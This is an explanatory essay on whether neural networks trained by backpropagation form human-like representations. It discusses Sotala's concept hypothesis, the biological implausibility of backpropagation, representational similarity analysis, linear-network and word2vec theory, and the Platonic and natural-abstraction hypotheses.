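# Human-like representations from biologically unrealistic machine learning: the evidence for and against learning modelled on the brain

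## The claim and how it can be tested

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers along weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Such networks underlie most current AI. Neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain could carry out the usual procedure for adjusting the weights, yet trained networks often group and relate things much as people do. For example, a picture of a dog tends to produce activity in a vision network that is more like the activity for a cat than the activity for a car. Researchers disagree about how deep this similarity is and whether a more brain-like way of learning would increase it.

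### The 2015 hypothesis

In *Concept Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala (2015) proposed that for a given task and kind of data there may be "an optimal way to organize the data that will naturally emerge". An AI and a person could then arrive at the same kinds of concepts "even if they were using very different mechanisms". Sotala was writing about AI safety, but the hypothesis concerns learning in general.

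A commenter, jacob_cannell, thought this too modest. He argued that once the criterion of success, the constraints and the data are fixed, only one best solution can exist, apart from equivalent ways of encoding it. (That is too strong, since two quite different solutions can tie for best.) Sotala replied that even if a best organisation exists, concluding that people and AIs share it takes two further assumptions: that the same organisation suits both living cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. He thought the first assumption probably false if taken literally, though a designer might get round this by building a system not wholly optimised for digital hardware. He expected the brain to come closer to the optimum in some domains than in others. He cited experiments which found that people combine sight and touch in a nearly optimal way, but he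 expected the brain to do worse at abstract mathematics, which is recent in evolutionary terms. So even the original hypothesis gives reason to expect AI representations to resemble human ones more closely in perception than in abstract mathematics.

An earlier workshop paper by Sotala raised a different possibility, that the brain forms its concepts using a fairly small set of rules. If so, engineers could build similar rules into an AI. The abstract, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, lists the need to compare human and AI representations among the major challenges. The learning mechanism matters a great deal if engineers must copy the brain's rules to get human-like concepts, but it may hardly matter if the task and the data mostly determine which concepts a system learns.

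### Answers, representations and learning

"Human-like" can refer to several claims, which people often confuse. A system may give the answers a person would give. It may have human-like representations, where a representation is the pattern of internal activity that encodes an item in a network or a brain. Or it may learn as humans do, changing its connections by a similar procedure.

None of these guarantees the others. Two pupils can reach the same answer to twelve times twelve through different inner processes, if one remembers it and the other works it out. Two people can have the same mental map of a city even if one learned it by walking the streets and the other by studying a plan. Sotala's hypothesis resembles the map example, since it predicts similar representations but allows for completely different learning.

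In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) compared image-processing networks with brain recordings from people looking at photographs. They concluded that networks and brains may share representational content but probably learn it through fundamentally different mechanisms.

The distinction also limits what a given piece of evidence can establish. If a chatbot rates dogs as more like cats than like cars, that is evidence about its answers. Researchers have to look at its internal activity to learn anything about its representations. Even detailed evidence about a trained network is at best indirect evidence about how it learned.

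### The ingredients of a trained network

Four things determine what a trained network is like. The architecture is the network's layers and how they connect before training. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the share of correct labels. The data are the examples the network trains on. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the connection strengths in response to those examples.

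The eight vision models that Raugel and colleagues compared differ in architecture and training objective. Some are convolutional networks, in which each unit responds to a small patch of the image, and others are transformers, in which every patch can exchange information with every other. Some learned from labelled pictures, one from filling in missing parts of pictures, and others from pairing pictures with text. All eight learned through backpropagation, the standard learning rule. If they all resemble the brain, the resemblance does not depend on one particular architecture or objective, but it might still depend on backpropagation.

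Most of the dispute is about the learning rule. Bengio, Lee and colleagues (2015) observed in *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* that the brain had inspired mostly the form of the computation in neural networks. The field lacked a credible account of how the learning rules of real neurons could train a network with many layers. The other ingredients matter too. Another reader of Sotala's post, torekp, asked whether anyone knows what criteria the brain's design satisfies, and how much the best solution would change if an AI's criteria were different. Even a perfectly brain-like learning rule would not answer that question, because it is about the objective.

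A procedure is biologically realistic if it uses only operations and signals that real neurons use, or that neuroscientists think they use. It can be realistic in some respects but not others. "Brain-inspired" is a looser term that covers any learning rule or design chosen because it resembles what the brain may do.

### Backpropagation on a small network

Any learning rule for a layered system must determine which connections to change after a mistake, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) introduces the problem with the example of a child who looks at a letter and names it wrongly. The fault may lie in connections in the visual areas, in the speech areas or somewhere between, and the mistake alone is not enough to identify which ones to change.

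Backpropagation solves this problem with calculus. Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units and one output, so it has two layers of weights. The input is 1, the weights from the input to the hidden units are 0.5 and 1, and the weights from the hidden units to the output are 2 and −1. The correct output is 1.

1. Forward pass. The hidden units take the values 0.5 and 1. The output is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0.
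2. Error. The target minus the output is 1.
3. Output weights. Each changes in proportion to the error times the activity that reaches it, which gives 0.5 and 1.
4. Backward pass. The hidden units have no targets of their own, so the procedure computes an error for each by multiplying the output error by the weight that leads from that unit to the output. This gives 2 and −1. More activity in one hidden unit would raise the output, which is too low, and more activity in the other would lower it further.
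5. Hidden weights. Each changes in proportion to its unit's error times the input, which gives 2 and −1.

With steps of one tenth that size, the weights into the hidden units become 0.7 and 0.9, and the weights out of them become 2.05 and −0.9. The same input now gives 0.7 × 2.05 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.625, so the error falls from 1 to 0.375. Training repeats this over many examples.

The general form is short. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, write the hidden activity as $h = W_0x$, the output as $y = Wh$ and the error as $e = y^* - y$, where $y^*$ is the target. Backpropagation then changes the weights by

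$$\Delta W \propto e\,h^T, \qquad \Delta W_0 \propto W^T e\,x^T.$$

The term $W^Te$ is the backward pass, which multiplies the output error by the forward weight matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Most practical networks apply a nonlinear function at each unit, so the backward pass also multiplies by the slope of that function at the unit's current activity. Deeper networks repeat the backward step layer by layer.

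### Why it looks wrong for a brain

Francis Crick, an early critic, judged most of the new neural nets "unrealistic in important respects" in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989). According to Lillicrap and colleagues, one of his reasons was that backpropagation, taken at face value, seems to need information to travel rapidly backwards along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals away from it.

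In the worked example, step 4 used the numbers 2 and −1 to compute the hidden errors. In a brain, those numbers would be the strengths of synapses, the junctions between neurons, at the far end of the hidden neurons' axons. The feedback path therefore has to match the forward connections exactly, and keep matching them as learning changes 2 to 2.05. This is the weight transport problem. Axons do carry material backwards, but Lillicrap and colleagues point out that they do so orders of magnitude too slowly to solve the problem. A second set of neurons could carry the errors instead, if its synapses matched the forward ones. Whittington and Bogacz note that two-way connections between cortical neurons are more common than chance would produce but are not always present, and that even where they exist, their strengths would still have to match.

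Backpropagation measures the error at the output, for the network as a whole, but every synapse further back needs a version fitted to its own neuron. In an ordinary artificial network, a separate algorithm works out these errors, and the brain has no obvious counterpart to it. Real synapses change in response to local signals, such as the activity of the two neurons they join. A single "better" or "worse" signal sent to all neurons alike would be much more plausible, since chemical messengers in the brain already spread widely. But Whittington and Bogacz report that learning from such a signal is slow and scales badly. Lillicrap and colleagues explain that the more neurons contribute to one overall score, the noisier the estimate of any single neuron's share.

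The remaining standard objection concerns timing. The backward pass uses the results of the forward pass, so it must wait for them, and the returning errors must not disturb the activities that the weight changes depend on. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a need for precise clocking between the two phases. Some proposed substitutes have a version of the same problem. Whittington and Bogacz discuss a model that applies one kind of weight change while the network predicts and the opposite kind once the target arrives. They add that it is unclear whether the brain has a signal to mark the current phase.

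Bengio and colleagues list four difficulties besides mirrored weights and clocking. The backward computation is purely linear, whereas neurons mix linear and nonlinear operations. It also requires the exact slope of each neuron's response. Neurons send spikes, which are all-or-nothing pulses, while artificial units send continuous values. It is also unclear where the targets would come from, although this problem arguably concerns the objective more than the learning rule.

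These objections apply to the textbook procedure. Whether the brain could run some approximation to it is a separate question, and opinion on that has changed. Whittington and Bogacz held that newer models had overturned a thirty-year dogma that backpropagation is too complicated for a brain. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* treats several of the objections as at least partly answered and the mirrored weights as the one that persists. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, still call implausibility a long-standing objection, but propose a cortical circuit that approximates backpropagation without separate phases. It is therefore more useful to specify which features of standard training are unrealistic, such as its mirrored weights or its timing, than to call all of it "biologically unrealistic".

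### Representational similarity analysis

The parts of a network do not correspond to the parts of a brain. A brain scanner records voxels, small blocks of tissue that each hold many thousands of neurons, and nothing pairs a given voxel with a given unit in the network. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing relations between items, testing whether the two systems represent the same pairs as similar and the same pairs as different. *Representational geometry*, a review of the method, stresses this advantage, which also applies when comparing two people or two species.

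There is also a theoretical reason to care about relations. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, argue that the mind represents a concept by something like a long list of numbers, which machine learning researchers call an embedding. The numbers mean little in isolation, and a concept gets its meaning from how its list relates to other lists and what the system computes with them. Their example from psychology is Roger Shepard's work on colour. His method recovered the colour wheel using only people's judgments of how similar pairs of colours are.

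*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the procedure, which starts with a set of items and the activity pattern each one evokes. The researcher computes a dissimilarity for every pair of patterns, often 1 minus their correlation, and arranges the results in a square table with zeros on the diagonal. A second table comes from the network or from people's ratings. The score is the correlation between the two tables.

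Three items are enough to work through by hand.

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Rank | Model dissimilarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| dog–car | 0.9 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| cat–car | 0.8 | 2 | 0.7 | 3 |

Both columns put dog and cat closest together. They disagree about which animal is further from the car. Spearman's rank correlation uses the differences between the ranks, here 0, 1 and −1, whose squares add up to 2. With three pairs it comes to

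$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3(3^2-1)} = 0.5.$$

The choice of correlation greatly affects the score. Kendall's rank correlation, which counts how many comparisons between pairs come out in the same order, gives 0.33 for the same table. Pearson's correlation, which uses the raw values, gives 0.96 because the disagreement is over small differences. Comparing scores from studies that use different measures therefore requires some care.

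Three items are also far too few. They make only three pairs, and a model that ordered those pairs at random would score 0.5 or better half the time, because three of the six possible orders score that high. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, a study of the visual system, used 96 items, which make 4,560 pairs.

### Encoding models

The main alternative to RSA predicts the brain recordings directly. An encoding model is a fitted linear map from a network's internal activity to brain activity. In the version that Raugel and colleagues use, $X$ holds the network's activity for each image, $Y$ holds the recorded brain activity for the same images, and the fit chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

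$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2.$$

The $\lambda$ term penalises large weights, which keeps the map from fitting noise. The researchers fit it on part of the images, predict brain activity for the rest, and correlate prediction with recording. They rotate through five such splits and average the results. ($W$ here has nothing to do with the network's own weights, which stay fixed throughout.)

A network may score well more easily with an encoding model than with RSA, because the fit can reweight features that the network and the brain weight quite differently. RSA in its basic form compares the network's geometry without reweighting it. A reliable score does not show that the network and the brain share a mechanism. Raugel and colleagues found that the error signals of backpropagation also predicted brain activity, although neither their timing nor their location in the brain matched what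 a brain running backpropagation should produce.

### What a score is worth

A correlation between a network and a brain means little unless it is compared with a baseline, which is the same network before training, when its connections are random. The untrained network already somewhat resembles the brain, because even random connections produce similar activity for similar pictures, and an architecture that responds patch by patch preserves much of a picture's layout. Raugel and colleagues trained one model, DINOv3, from scratch and found that its encoding scores rose roughly with the logarithm of training time. Such a rise reflects the combined effect of the objective, the data and the learning rule. To isolate the effect of the learning rule, an experimenter has to change it and hold the rest constant.

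The noise ceiling estimates the best score any model could reach on the given data. It lies below 1 because recordings are noisy and people differ. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes how to set upper and lower bounds on it for RSA. The upper bound is the score of the dissimilarity table that best fits all the participants at once. No model can beat this score, but it is too high because the table also fits the participants' noise. For the lower bound, the researcher builds the best table from all participants but one, tests it on the person left out, and repeats this for each person. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, a study of hearing, used this kind of lower bound as its ceiling, correlating each listener's table with the average of the others'.

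Low raw scores can therefore mislead. In the magnetic recordings that Raugel and colleagues used, the layers of DINOv3 all peaked at a correlation of about 0.079. Whether that is a poor result depends on how much of the signal was predictable at all. Suppose, using invented figures, that an untrained network scores 0.15, the trained one scores 0.30, and the ceiling is 0.40. Training has then closed 60 per cent of the gap between the untrained network's score and the ceiling. If a model reaches the ceiling, these data give no grounds to reject it, but a larger set of recordings might still expose a difference.

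## Why different learning rules could arrive at the same relations

If two systems learn from the same experience by different procedures, and RSA finds the same items similar in both, a natural explanation is that the relations are in the data and any learner good at the task will pick them up. Researchers have proved a version of this for some simple networks, and their proofs also show where the explanation fails.

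### A network that learns about animals and plants

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives the identity of an item, such as a canary, and must output the item's properties. The network is linear, meaning that its units only multiply and add. Its output is $\hat y = W_2W_1x$, where the weights $W_1$ connect the input to a hidden layer and $W_2$ connect the hidden layer to the properties. A single layer with weights $W_2W_1$ would compute the same output, so the hidden layer doesn't expand what the network can express, but it does change how the network learns. The equations describing that learning are simple enough to solve exactly.

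One of their examples uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Here is a slightly larger version of it.

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites such a table as a sum of patterns. Each pattern pairs a way of dividing up the items with the properties that go with that division, and a number called the singular value measures the pattern's strength. For this table, counting shared properties is enough to find the patterns. Each item has three properties, shares two of them with its closest relative and shares one with each item from the other kingdom:

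$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the list (1, 1, 1, 1) by $G$ scales it by 7. The list (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, is scaled by 3. Multiplying by $G$ does not change the lists (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which separate canary from salmon and oak from rose, so their factors are both 1. The singular values are the square roots of these four factors, which are √7 ≈ 2.65, √3 ≈ 1.73, 1 and 1.

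Saxe and colleagues proved that if the weights start small, the learning steps are small and the inputs are roughly uncorrelated, the network learns each pattern separately. The pattern's strength in the network follows an S-shaped curve from a tiny starting value $\epsilon$ up to its singular value $s$, in a time of about

$$t=\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon},$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, the pattern common to all four items takes 3.0 units, animals against plants takes 4.3, and the differences between individual items take 6.9. So the network learns what everything has in common, then the broad division, then the details. Psychologists have long argued that children's concepts develop from broad to fine in much the same way.

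The theory also explains some mistakes the network makes during learning. Its prediction that a salmon flies is the sum of what each pattern contributes. The shared pattern contributes 0.25 because one item in four flies, and the animal pattern adds another 0.25 because half of the animals fly. The pattern that separates canary from salmon then subtracts 0.5, which brings the prediction to zero. If each stage finished before the next began, the prediction would climb to 0.5 before falling. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, the stages overlap and the prediction peaks at about 0.38, although the network has never seen a flying salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones, which nobody taught them.

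A network with a single layer of weights ends up with the same table of answers. Its learning time is $\tau\ln(s/\epsilon)$, which gives 7.9, 7.5 and 6.9 units, so it learns nearly everything at once, and it provably never goes through the flying-salmon phase. The data therefore determine what both networks eventually learn, but the sequence of stages depends on how the network learns. The proof assumes backpropagation, and in experiments that varied the learning rule, only some rules reproduced the human sequence.

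The same mathematics says which groupings a network will learn at all. Imagine a category of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ features, hidden in a noisy table of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features. Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as

$$C=\mathrm{SNR}\,\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}},$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. Below a coherence of 1 the network does not learn the category. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features with an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26 and gets learned, while one of 30 and 30 has 0.71 and does not. Two such networks with quite different starting weights should find the same categories and miss the same ones.

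People do not always fit the theory, which by default gives the advantage to the broadest category. They are quicker to name a robin as a bird than as an animal or a robin. Saxe and colleagues could reproduce this preference only with data in which categories at the middle level are actively unlike one another. They also concede that a linear network captures very little of what people do with concepts, since it cannot handle context or work out causes.

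A more basic reason for caution is that a person chose the properties in the table. Someone who thinks "moves" and "has roots" are worth recording already sees the world in terms of animals and plants. The theory explains how a network extracts that structure, but it cannot explain why a system with other senses or interests would start from the same table.

### The same answers from a different hidden layer

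So far the argument concerns the network's answers. Its hidden layer is a different matter, and here the data alone settle much less.

Two networks both reproduce the animal-and-plant table perfectly. One has the smallest weights that can do so. The other has four hidden units, each of which responds to exactly one item, and its second layer stores the whole table. The similarities below are cosines of the angle between two hidden patterns, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common.

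| Network | Canary–salmon | Canary–oak | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 0.37 | 0.14 | 12.8 |
| One unit per item | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Both networks answer every question in the table correctly, but only the smallest-weight network represents a canary as more similar to a salmon than to an oak. Infinitely many other solutions exist, because inserting any invertible matrix $Q$ between the layers and cancelling it with its inverse can rearrange the hidden layer almost arbitrarily without changing the answers.

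The difference affects how the networks generalize. Suppose each is trained to associate canaries with an unfamiliar property, adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. By a formula that Saxe and colleagues derive, the smallest-weight network then predicts the property with a strength of 0.37 for salmon and 0.14 for oaks. The one-unit-per-item network predicts it only for canaries. Like the smallest-weight network, a person would presumably guess salmon before oaks.

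Saxe and colleagues proved that if two networks learn the same environment with the smallest possible weights, they must have identical tables of hidden similarities, even though their individual units respond quite differently. In simulations, networks that started with small random weights came close to this result. Two networks that started with large random weights computed the same answers but had different hidden similarities.

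Saxe and colleagues speculate that this could explain why RSA finds similar representational structure in the high-level visual cortex of humans and monkeys. They suggest that both brains may find solutions with minimal synaptic strengths. But nobody has shown that brains minimise any such quantity, and the similarity could have other causes, such as a common ancestor.

If many solutions fit the data equally well, the learning rule and its starting point determine which one the model learns. Two rules that tend toward the same kind of solution will produce the same representations, however differently they compute the changes to the model.

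### Counting words instead of training a network

Nobody writes out a property table for a language model, so the theory might not apply outside toy examples. The clearest case beyond them is word2vec, a popular program from 2013 that learns an embedding for each word from ordinary text. Its main method, skip-gram with negative sampling, pairs each word with a neighbouring word, called the context. For each pair that occurs in the text, it adjusts the two embeddings to raise their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching numbers. It also draws $k$ random pairs for each real one and lowers their dot products.

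In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure is aiming at. Write $\#(w,c)$ for the number of times word $w$ occurs with context $c$, $|D|$ for the total number of pairs, and $x$ for the dot product. The part of the objective that concerns this pair is

$$\#(w,c)\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\log\sigma(-x),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The left-hand term rewards a high dot product for real pairs, and the right-hand term rewards a low one for random pairs. Setting the derivative to zero balances the two and gives

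$$x=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k.$$

The first part of this formula is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Linguists were using it decades before word2vec. Suppose a text yields a million pairs, with "dog" appearing in 1,000 of them and "bark" in 500. The two words would be expected to occur together 0.5 times by chance. If they actually occur together 20 times, the ratio is 40 and the PMI is about 3.7. With $k=5$, the target dot product is 3.7 − 1.6 = 2.1.

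So word2vec's training indirectly factorises a table that anyone could build by counting. Levy and Goldberg then computed the table directly from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia text, replaced its negative entries with zeros, and used its rows as word representations. In a second version, they compressed the table to 1,000 numbers per word with SVD. They compared both versions with word2vec on two sets of human similarity ratings, scored by rank correlation, and on analogy questions such as "good is to best as smart is to what?". These are the best results for each method.

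| Method | WordSim353 ratings | MEN ratings | Mixed analogies | Grammatical analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.666 | 0.716 | 61.9% | 62.7% |
| Table of counts | 0.687 | 0.721 | 65.5% | 46.6% |
| Table compressed by SVD | 0.691 | 0.735 | 56.7% | 44.8% |

The three methods match human similarity ratings about equally well, with counting perhaps slightly ahead. This is good evidence that gradual weight adjustment is not what makes word2vec's similarities human-like. Skip-gram does much better on grammatical analogies, however. Levy and Goldberg conjecture that this is because it gives more influence to frequent pairs, and these analogies depend on very common words such as "the" and "had". If they are right, the gap comes from a difference in the objective, since SVD weights every cell of the table equally.

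Their results also count against the idea that approaching the optimum is what makes a system human-like. With $k$ at 15, the SVD version missed the best possible value of word2vec's objective by 265 per cent and skip-gram by only 6 per cent, yet the two correlated almost equally well with the WordSim353 ratings, at 0.661 and 0.666.

### Which relations survive compression

Levy and Goldberg's formula holds exactly only if embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table. In practice they never do, since a vocabulary may have nearly 200,000 words and an embedding only a few hundred numbers. Embeddings must therefore lose some of the relations in the table, and which ones they lose could depend on the learning procedure.

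Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation of this problem. They replaced word2vec's objective with a polynomial that matches it when the embeddings are small, used one embedding per word for both roles, and chose weightings that play down very frequent pairs. Training then amounts to minimising

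$$\|WW^T-M^*\|^2,\qquad M^*_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

where $W$ holds the embeddings, $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The entries of $M^*$ resemble PMI for pairs that occur about as often as chance predicts. For pairs that never occur together, PMI runs off to minus infinity while $M^*$ stops at −2. This matters because a method that tries to match PMI by least squares spends most of its effort on such pairs.

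The solution closely resembles the one for Saxe and colleagues' network. Training adds the strongest patterns of $M^*$ to the embeddings one at a time, each along an S-shaped curve, until no dimensions are left. When Karkada and colleagues trained these models on Wikipedia, the results closely matched those of word2vec, and each of the leading patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic. So for this task one can compute what the network will learn, and when, from word counts without any training. The proof depends on the chosen weighting, however. For an arbitrary weighting, there is no known efficient method even for finding the best compressed table.

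In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) report that analogies such as king–queen and man–woman remain even if one deletes every co-occurrence of the paired words from the text, so these relations need not come from individual pairs. They explain this with a model in which each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, that affect which other words it appears with. The words that appear with "king" then differ from those that appear with "queen" in the same way as for "man" and "woman".

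Categories emerge in a similar way. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) started from WordNet, a dictionary in which people have arranged nouns in a hierarchy, so that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They found that how often two words occur together falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the hierarchy. From this they proved that, in an idealised symmetrical tree, the strongest pattern apart from the one all words share must separate the broadest branches, and later patterns must separate finer ones. In word2vec, one pattern splits animals from plants, and the next two split birds from fish and flowers from trees, much as in the canary table.

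Nava and Wyart found the same arrangement in Gemma 2B, a Google language model with about two billion weights. Gemma is a deep nonlinear network trained to predict the next word. Its architecture and objective differ from word2vec's, which makes the agreement more impressive than another result from a linear model would be. However, the test used simple material, namely words with only one candidate sense, mostly arranged in regular trees in which each branch splits in two. Nava and Wyart also computed their word2vec embeddings directly from the strongest patterns of $M^*$ instead of training them, so the agreement is between a counting method and a network trained through backpropagation. This leaves open whether a more brain-like learning rule would find the same arrangement.

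The order in which a model learns relations is again less robust than the relations themselves. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to a simplified model of next-word prediction and likewise treats concepts as the main patterns in the statistics of the text. With an ordinary squared error, the model can learn the patterns at different speeds, as Saxe and colleagues' network does. Weighting the errors suitably makes it learn them all at the same time.

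These results support quite well the limited claim that methods will agree about which words are similar if they learn from the same text and retain its strongest patterns. The claim holds even for plain counting, which is not a model of the brain. But people wrote the text, and its statistics already reflect how they divide up the world. A system could therefore learn human categories from the text even if those categories were neither natural nor optimal.

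### Is there only one best solution?

Jacob Cannell replied to Sotala that there is only one best solution, apart from equivalent encodings. If he is right, this dependence on human writing would disappear. No real system finds the exact optimum, so Cannell added a weaker claim that the range of possible solutions shrinks to a point as systems approach the optimum.

The animal-and-plant networks are a problem for both versions. If the criterion is getting the answers right, the smallest-weight network and the one-unit-per-item network are both exactly optimal, so getting closer to the optimum doesn't make their representations more alike. Cannell could call them equivalent encodings of one solution. The claim would then be true, but we could no longer use it to predict whether a canary will be represented as more like a salmon than like an oak. Or he could add small weights to the criterion,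 which makes the hidden similarities unique in this example, but he would then need evidence that brains and machines share that extra criterion.

Cannell also answered the two assumptions that Sotala had added. On whether the same organisation suits both cells and computers, he pointed to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. Its neurons respond to small striped patches at particular angles. These patches resemble mathematical functions called Gabor filters, and machine vision systems trained on natural images usually learn similar filters in their first layer. This is a real case of convergence between very different materials, but it is also about the most favourable case available, because edges and stripes are so prominent in natural images that detecting them would help with many different objectives.

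Cannell argued that the brain's closeness to the optimum should be judged relative to its available computing power. He also rejected Sotala's suspicion that the brain is poorly organised for abstract mathematics, because he thought the cortex starts with random connections and uses one general learning algorithm for everything from vision to physics. Sotala agreed that there was good evidence for such an algorithm, but replied that evolution would still have tuned its settings to the tasks our ancestors faced, so a different algorithm might learn mathematics better and represent it differently. Cannell accepted that specialised learning algorithms can be highly effective in some domains, which seems to concede much of Sotala's point.

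In another exchange in the same thread, a commenter called Houshalter doubted that the brain uses anything better than gradient descent, because brains are noisy and get to see most things only once. He added that an algorithm ten times as efficient would only make training somewhat faster. If speed were the only difference, the learning rule would not change what a system learns.

With limited experience, however, learning speed also affects the result. In the canary example, after three units of time the network has learned 95 per cent of the pattern that separates animals from plants. A learner that follows the same curves at half the speed has learned 9 per cent of it. Both would eventually reach the same result, but if their experience stopped there, the first would have the concept of an animal and the second would hardly have begun to form it. Such a difference is plausible in practice,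 because children learn from far less text than language models do.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known recent case for convergence. It proposes that as networks grow and take on more tasks, their representations move towards a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and the paper treats pictures and text as different shadows of the same world.

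They give three reasons to expect this. First, fewer representations work for a network that must do many tasks, because each task rules some out. Second, a larger network is more likely to find a good solution if one exists. Third, deep networks tend to learn simple solutions among those that fit. Like small weights in the canary example, this tendency is needed to narrow down the solutions that fit.

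Their mathematical argument again relies on co-occurrence. It assumes a world of discrete events, some of which tend to happen close together. Certain networks, such as word2vec, learn by making the representations of observations that occur together more similar and those of random pairs less similar. In the ideal case, the dot product of two representations then equals the PMI of the observations, plus a constant. If each event produces exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share a picture or a description, then pictures and descriptions both have the same co-occurrence probabilities as the events. A vision network and a language network would therefore learn the same table of similarities without being trained on each other's data.

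The argument depends mainly on the premise that every observation identifies its event, which is false of ordinary pictures and sentences. A photograph of a street shows the exact colour of each door, which a caption is unlikely to mention. The sentence "the lease expires in March" describes something a camera can't record. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect representations to converge only to the extent that the two kinds of data carry the same information.

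Huh and colleagues offer suggestive evidence. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks were more alike. They then gave captioned pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and language models, and checked whether a picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The match was better for more capable language models, but the best scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. The trained models had all learned through backpropagation, so even perfect agreement between them could not show that the learning rule is unimportant.

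*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), a later re-analysis, weakens part of the result. It showed that common similarity measures give higher scores to wider and deeper networks even where there is no real agreement. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which items correspond, recomputing the score, and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, including between pictures and text, but agreement about the actual distances did not.

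There is now better evidence that networks share close relations, such as cats being similar to dogs, than that they share the whole map of concepts. This doesn't quite fit the linear theory, in which the broadest divisions are the strongest patterns and so should be the easiest to share. One possible reason is that the theory gives every network the same table, whereas text and pictures have different statistics.

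### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In his 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from the physical world and barely mentions networks. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effect on something far away takes only a few summary numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, because the details of individual molecules have little effect at that distance. Wentworth conjectures that most physical systems have such small summaries, that these summaries are roughly the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of minds would learn them.

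Wentworth's later work with David Lorell makes this more precise. Consider 1,000 flips of a biased coin, split into two halves. Someone who knows the coin's bias learns nothing more about one half from seeing the other, and either half alone is enough to estimate the bias to within about two percentage points. Wentworth and Lorell call a summary with both properties a natural latent.

In the idealised case where either half determines the summary exactly, any two natural latents must match. Suppose two agents use natural latents A and B. Once A is fixed, the halves are independent of each other, but each still determines B. Two independent variables can each determine B only if B has a single possible value, so fixing A also fixes B. By the same reasoning, fixing B fixes A. Each agent's concept can therefore be translated into the other's, and the proof does not depend on how either agent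 learned.

The conditions are demanding, though. Both agents must make the same predictions about the same observations, divided into the same parts, and a natural latent must exist. One plausibly exists, at least approximately, for coins and gases, but it is much less clear that one exists for "chair", let alone "fairness". *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) found that the theorems available at the time left several of the main claims without support, including the claim that different minds will converge.

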